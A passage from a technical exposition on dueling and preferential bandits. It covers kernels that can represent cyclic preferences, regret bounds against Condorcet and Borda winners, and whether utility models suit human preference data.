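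With the dueling kernel, a win for A over B also raises A's estimated chance against C. With $k_S$, that win doesn't change the estimate if the actions are unrelated, so the learner has to estimate each pair separately. For 275 unrelated restaurants, that means 37,675 quantities instead of the 274 needed with the dueling kernel.

Adding a constant $c > 0$ to $k$ before forming the products gives a compromise:

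$$k_S + c\,k_D,$$

where $k_D$ is the dueling kernel. The model then has a part that behaves like a utility difference and a part that can represent cycles. A larger $c$ favours the utility part. In the earlier example with restaurants on a line from mild to hot, the duel of position 1 against 0 and the duel of position 1 against 3 have a value of −0.071 under $k_S$ and 0.269 under $k_D$. With $c = 1$ the sum is 0.198, so a win in one duel again counts in favour of position 1 in the other.

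Some guarantees extend to this model. The proof of MaxMinLCB's confidence band needs a bound on the norm of $h$, but $h$ need not be a utility difference. MR-LPF's regret proof bounds regret in win probabilities and does not need utilities, so it also carries over, with the same gap, if there is a Condorcet winner (an action that beats every other with probability at least one half). MaxMinLCB's regret proof carries over only for the leader, because the follower's bound relies on utility differences adding up.

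The information gain is larger with $k_S$ because its eigenvalues are products of two eigenvalues of $k$. For the linear kernel in 32 dimensions, the number of coefficients rises from 32 to 496. For the squared exponential kernel, the information gain grows as $\log^{2d+1}T$ instead of $\log^{d+1}T$. For Matérn kernels, the power of $T$ stays the same and only the logarithmic factors grow, if $h$ belongs to this smooth class.

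These algorithms fail when there is no Condorcet winner. If A, B and C form a cycle, MR-LPF eventually eliminates all three because each one loses to another.

### Regret against the Borda winner

A learner can instead look for the Borda winner, the action that maximizes the Borda function, which exists even when preferences form cycles. The Borda winner can differ from the Condorcet winner. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time, A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner, with a score of 0.66 to A's 0.51.

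The $T^{2/3}$ lower bounds on Borda regret also depend on the number of actions or features. Saha and colleagues' bound is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for $K$ actions. Wu and colleagues prove a bound of order $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ for generalized linear models, in which $h(x,x')$ is a linear function of $d$ known features of the pair. These features change sign when the actions swap places, so the model can represent cycles.

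The hard case has a group of good actions and a group of bad ones. Any two good actions tie when compared, but they differ slightly in how often they beat the bad ones. The learner can find the Borda winner only by showing bad actions, and each one shown adds at least ¼ to regret.

Suppose each of $d$ unknown signs shifts a good action's win probability by $\delta$. Learning the signs takes about $1/\delta^2$ duels with bad actions, which adds regret of the same order. Without these duels, the learner loses about $d\delta$ per round, or $d\delta T$ in total. The two amounts of regret are equal at $\delta = (dT)^{-1/3}$, which gives a rough rate of $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$.

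The hard case cannot occur under the Bradley–Terry model, because two actions that tie have equal utilities and therefore beat any third action equally often. With linear utilities, the best algorithms achieve regret of about $d\sqrt{T}$, and Wu and colleagues note that this rate also applies to Borda regret. For $d = 32$ and a million comparisons, ignoring constants, $d\sqrt{T}$ is 32,000, while $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ is about 101,000.

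Wu and colleagues nearly match their lower bound with an algorithm that explores first and then keeps showing its estimated winner. With few actions, a version of it achieves regret of order $(d\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to other logarithmic factors.

### Is a utility model good enough?

Researchers who use utility models usually treat contradictory answers as noise. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), for example, includes a noise-level parameter to account for inconsistent users and measurement errors. Ou and colleagues object that researchers often assume reversed choices are noise without examining why people reverse them.

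Predictive accuracy offers some support for utility models. In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery* (2025), a Gaussian process utility model predicted about 80% of experts' held-out comparisons of drug candidates in a preliminary test. But the researchers derived these comparisons from the experts' rankings, which cannot contain cycles. The test therefore shows that four chemical properties help predict the rankings, but it doesn't show whether experts would be consistent if they compared each pair separately.

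Wu and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry model's consistency conditions are unlikely to hold in practice. One condition is that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Their example of a violation is a cycle among basketball teams, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but this is not evidence about a single person's choices.

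The case for a utility model is stronger when one person answers a few dozen questions. That is too little data for a general model to learn a separate preference for each pair, and a utility model can find a good option even if some of its win probabilities are wrong. A general model is easier to justify with thousands of answers from people with different tastes, because pooling their answers can create cycles even if each person is consistent, and there is enough data to detect those cycles.

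The experimenter can fit the combined kernel $k_S + c\,k_D$ and the dueling kernel alone to the same answers, then compare their predictions on held-out duels. The data must include sets of three options in which people compared all three pairs several times, since a chain of consecutive comparisons cannot reveal a cycle. If the combined kernel does not predict better, the learner can use the dueling kernel alone and keep the faster rates of the utility model.
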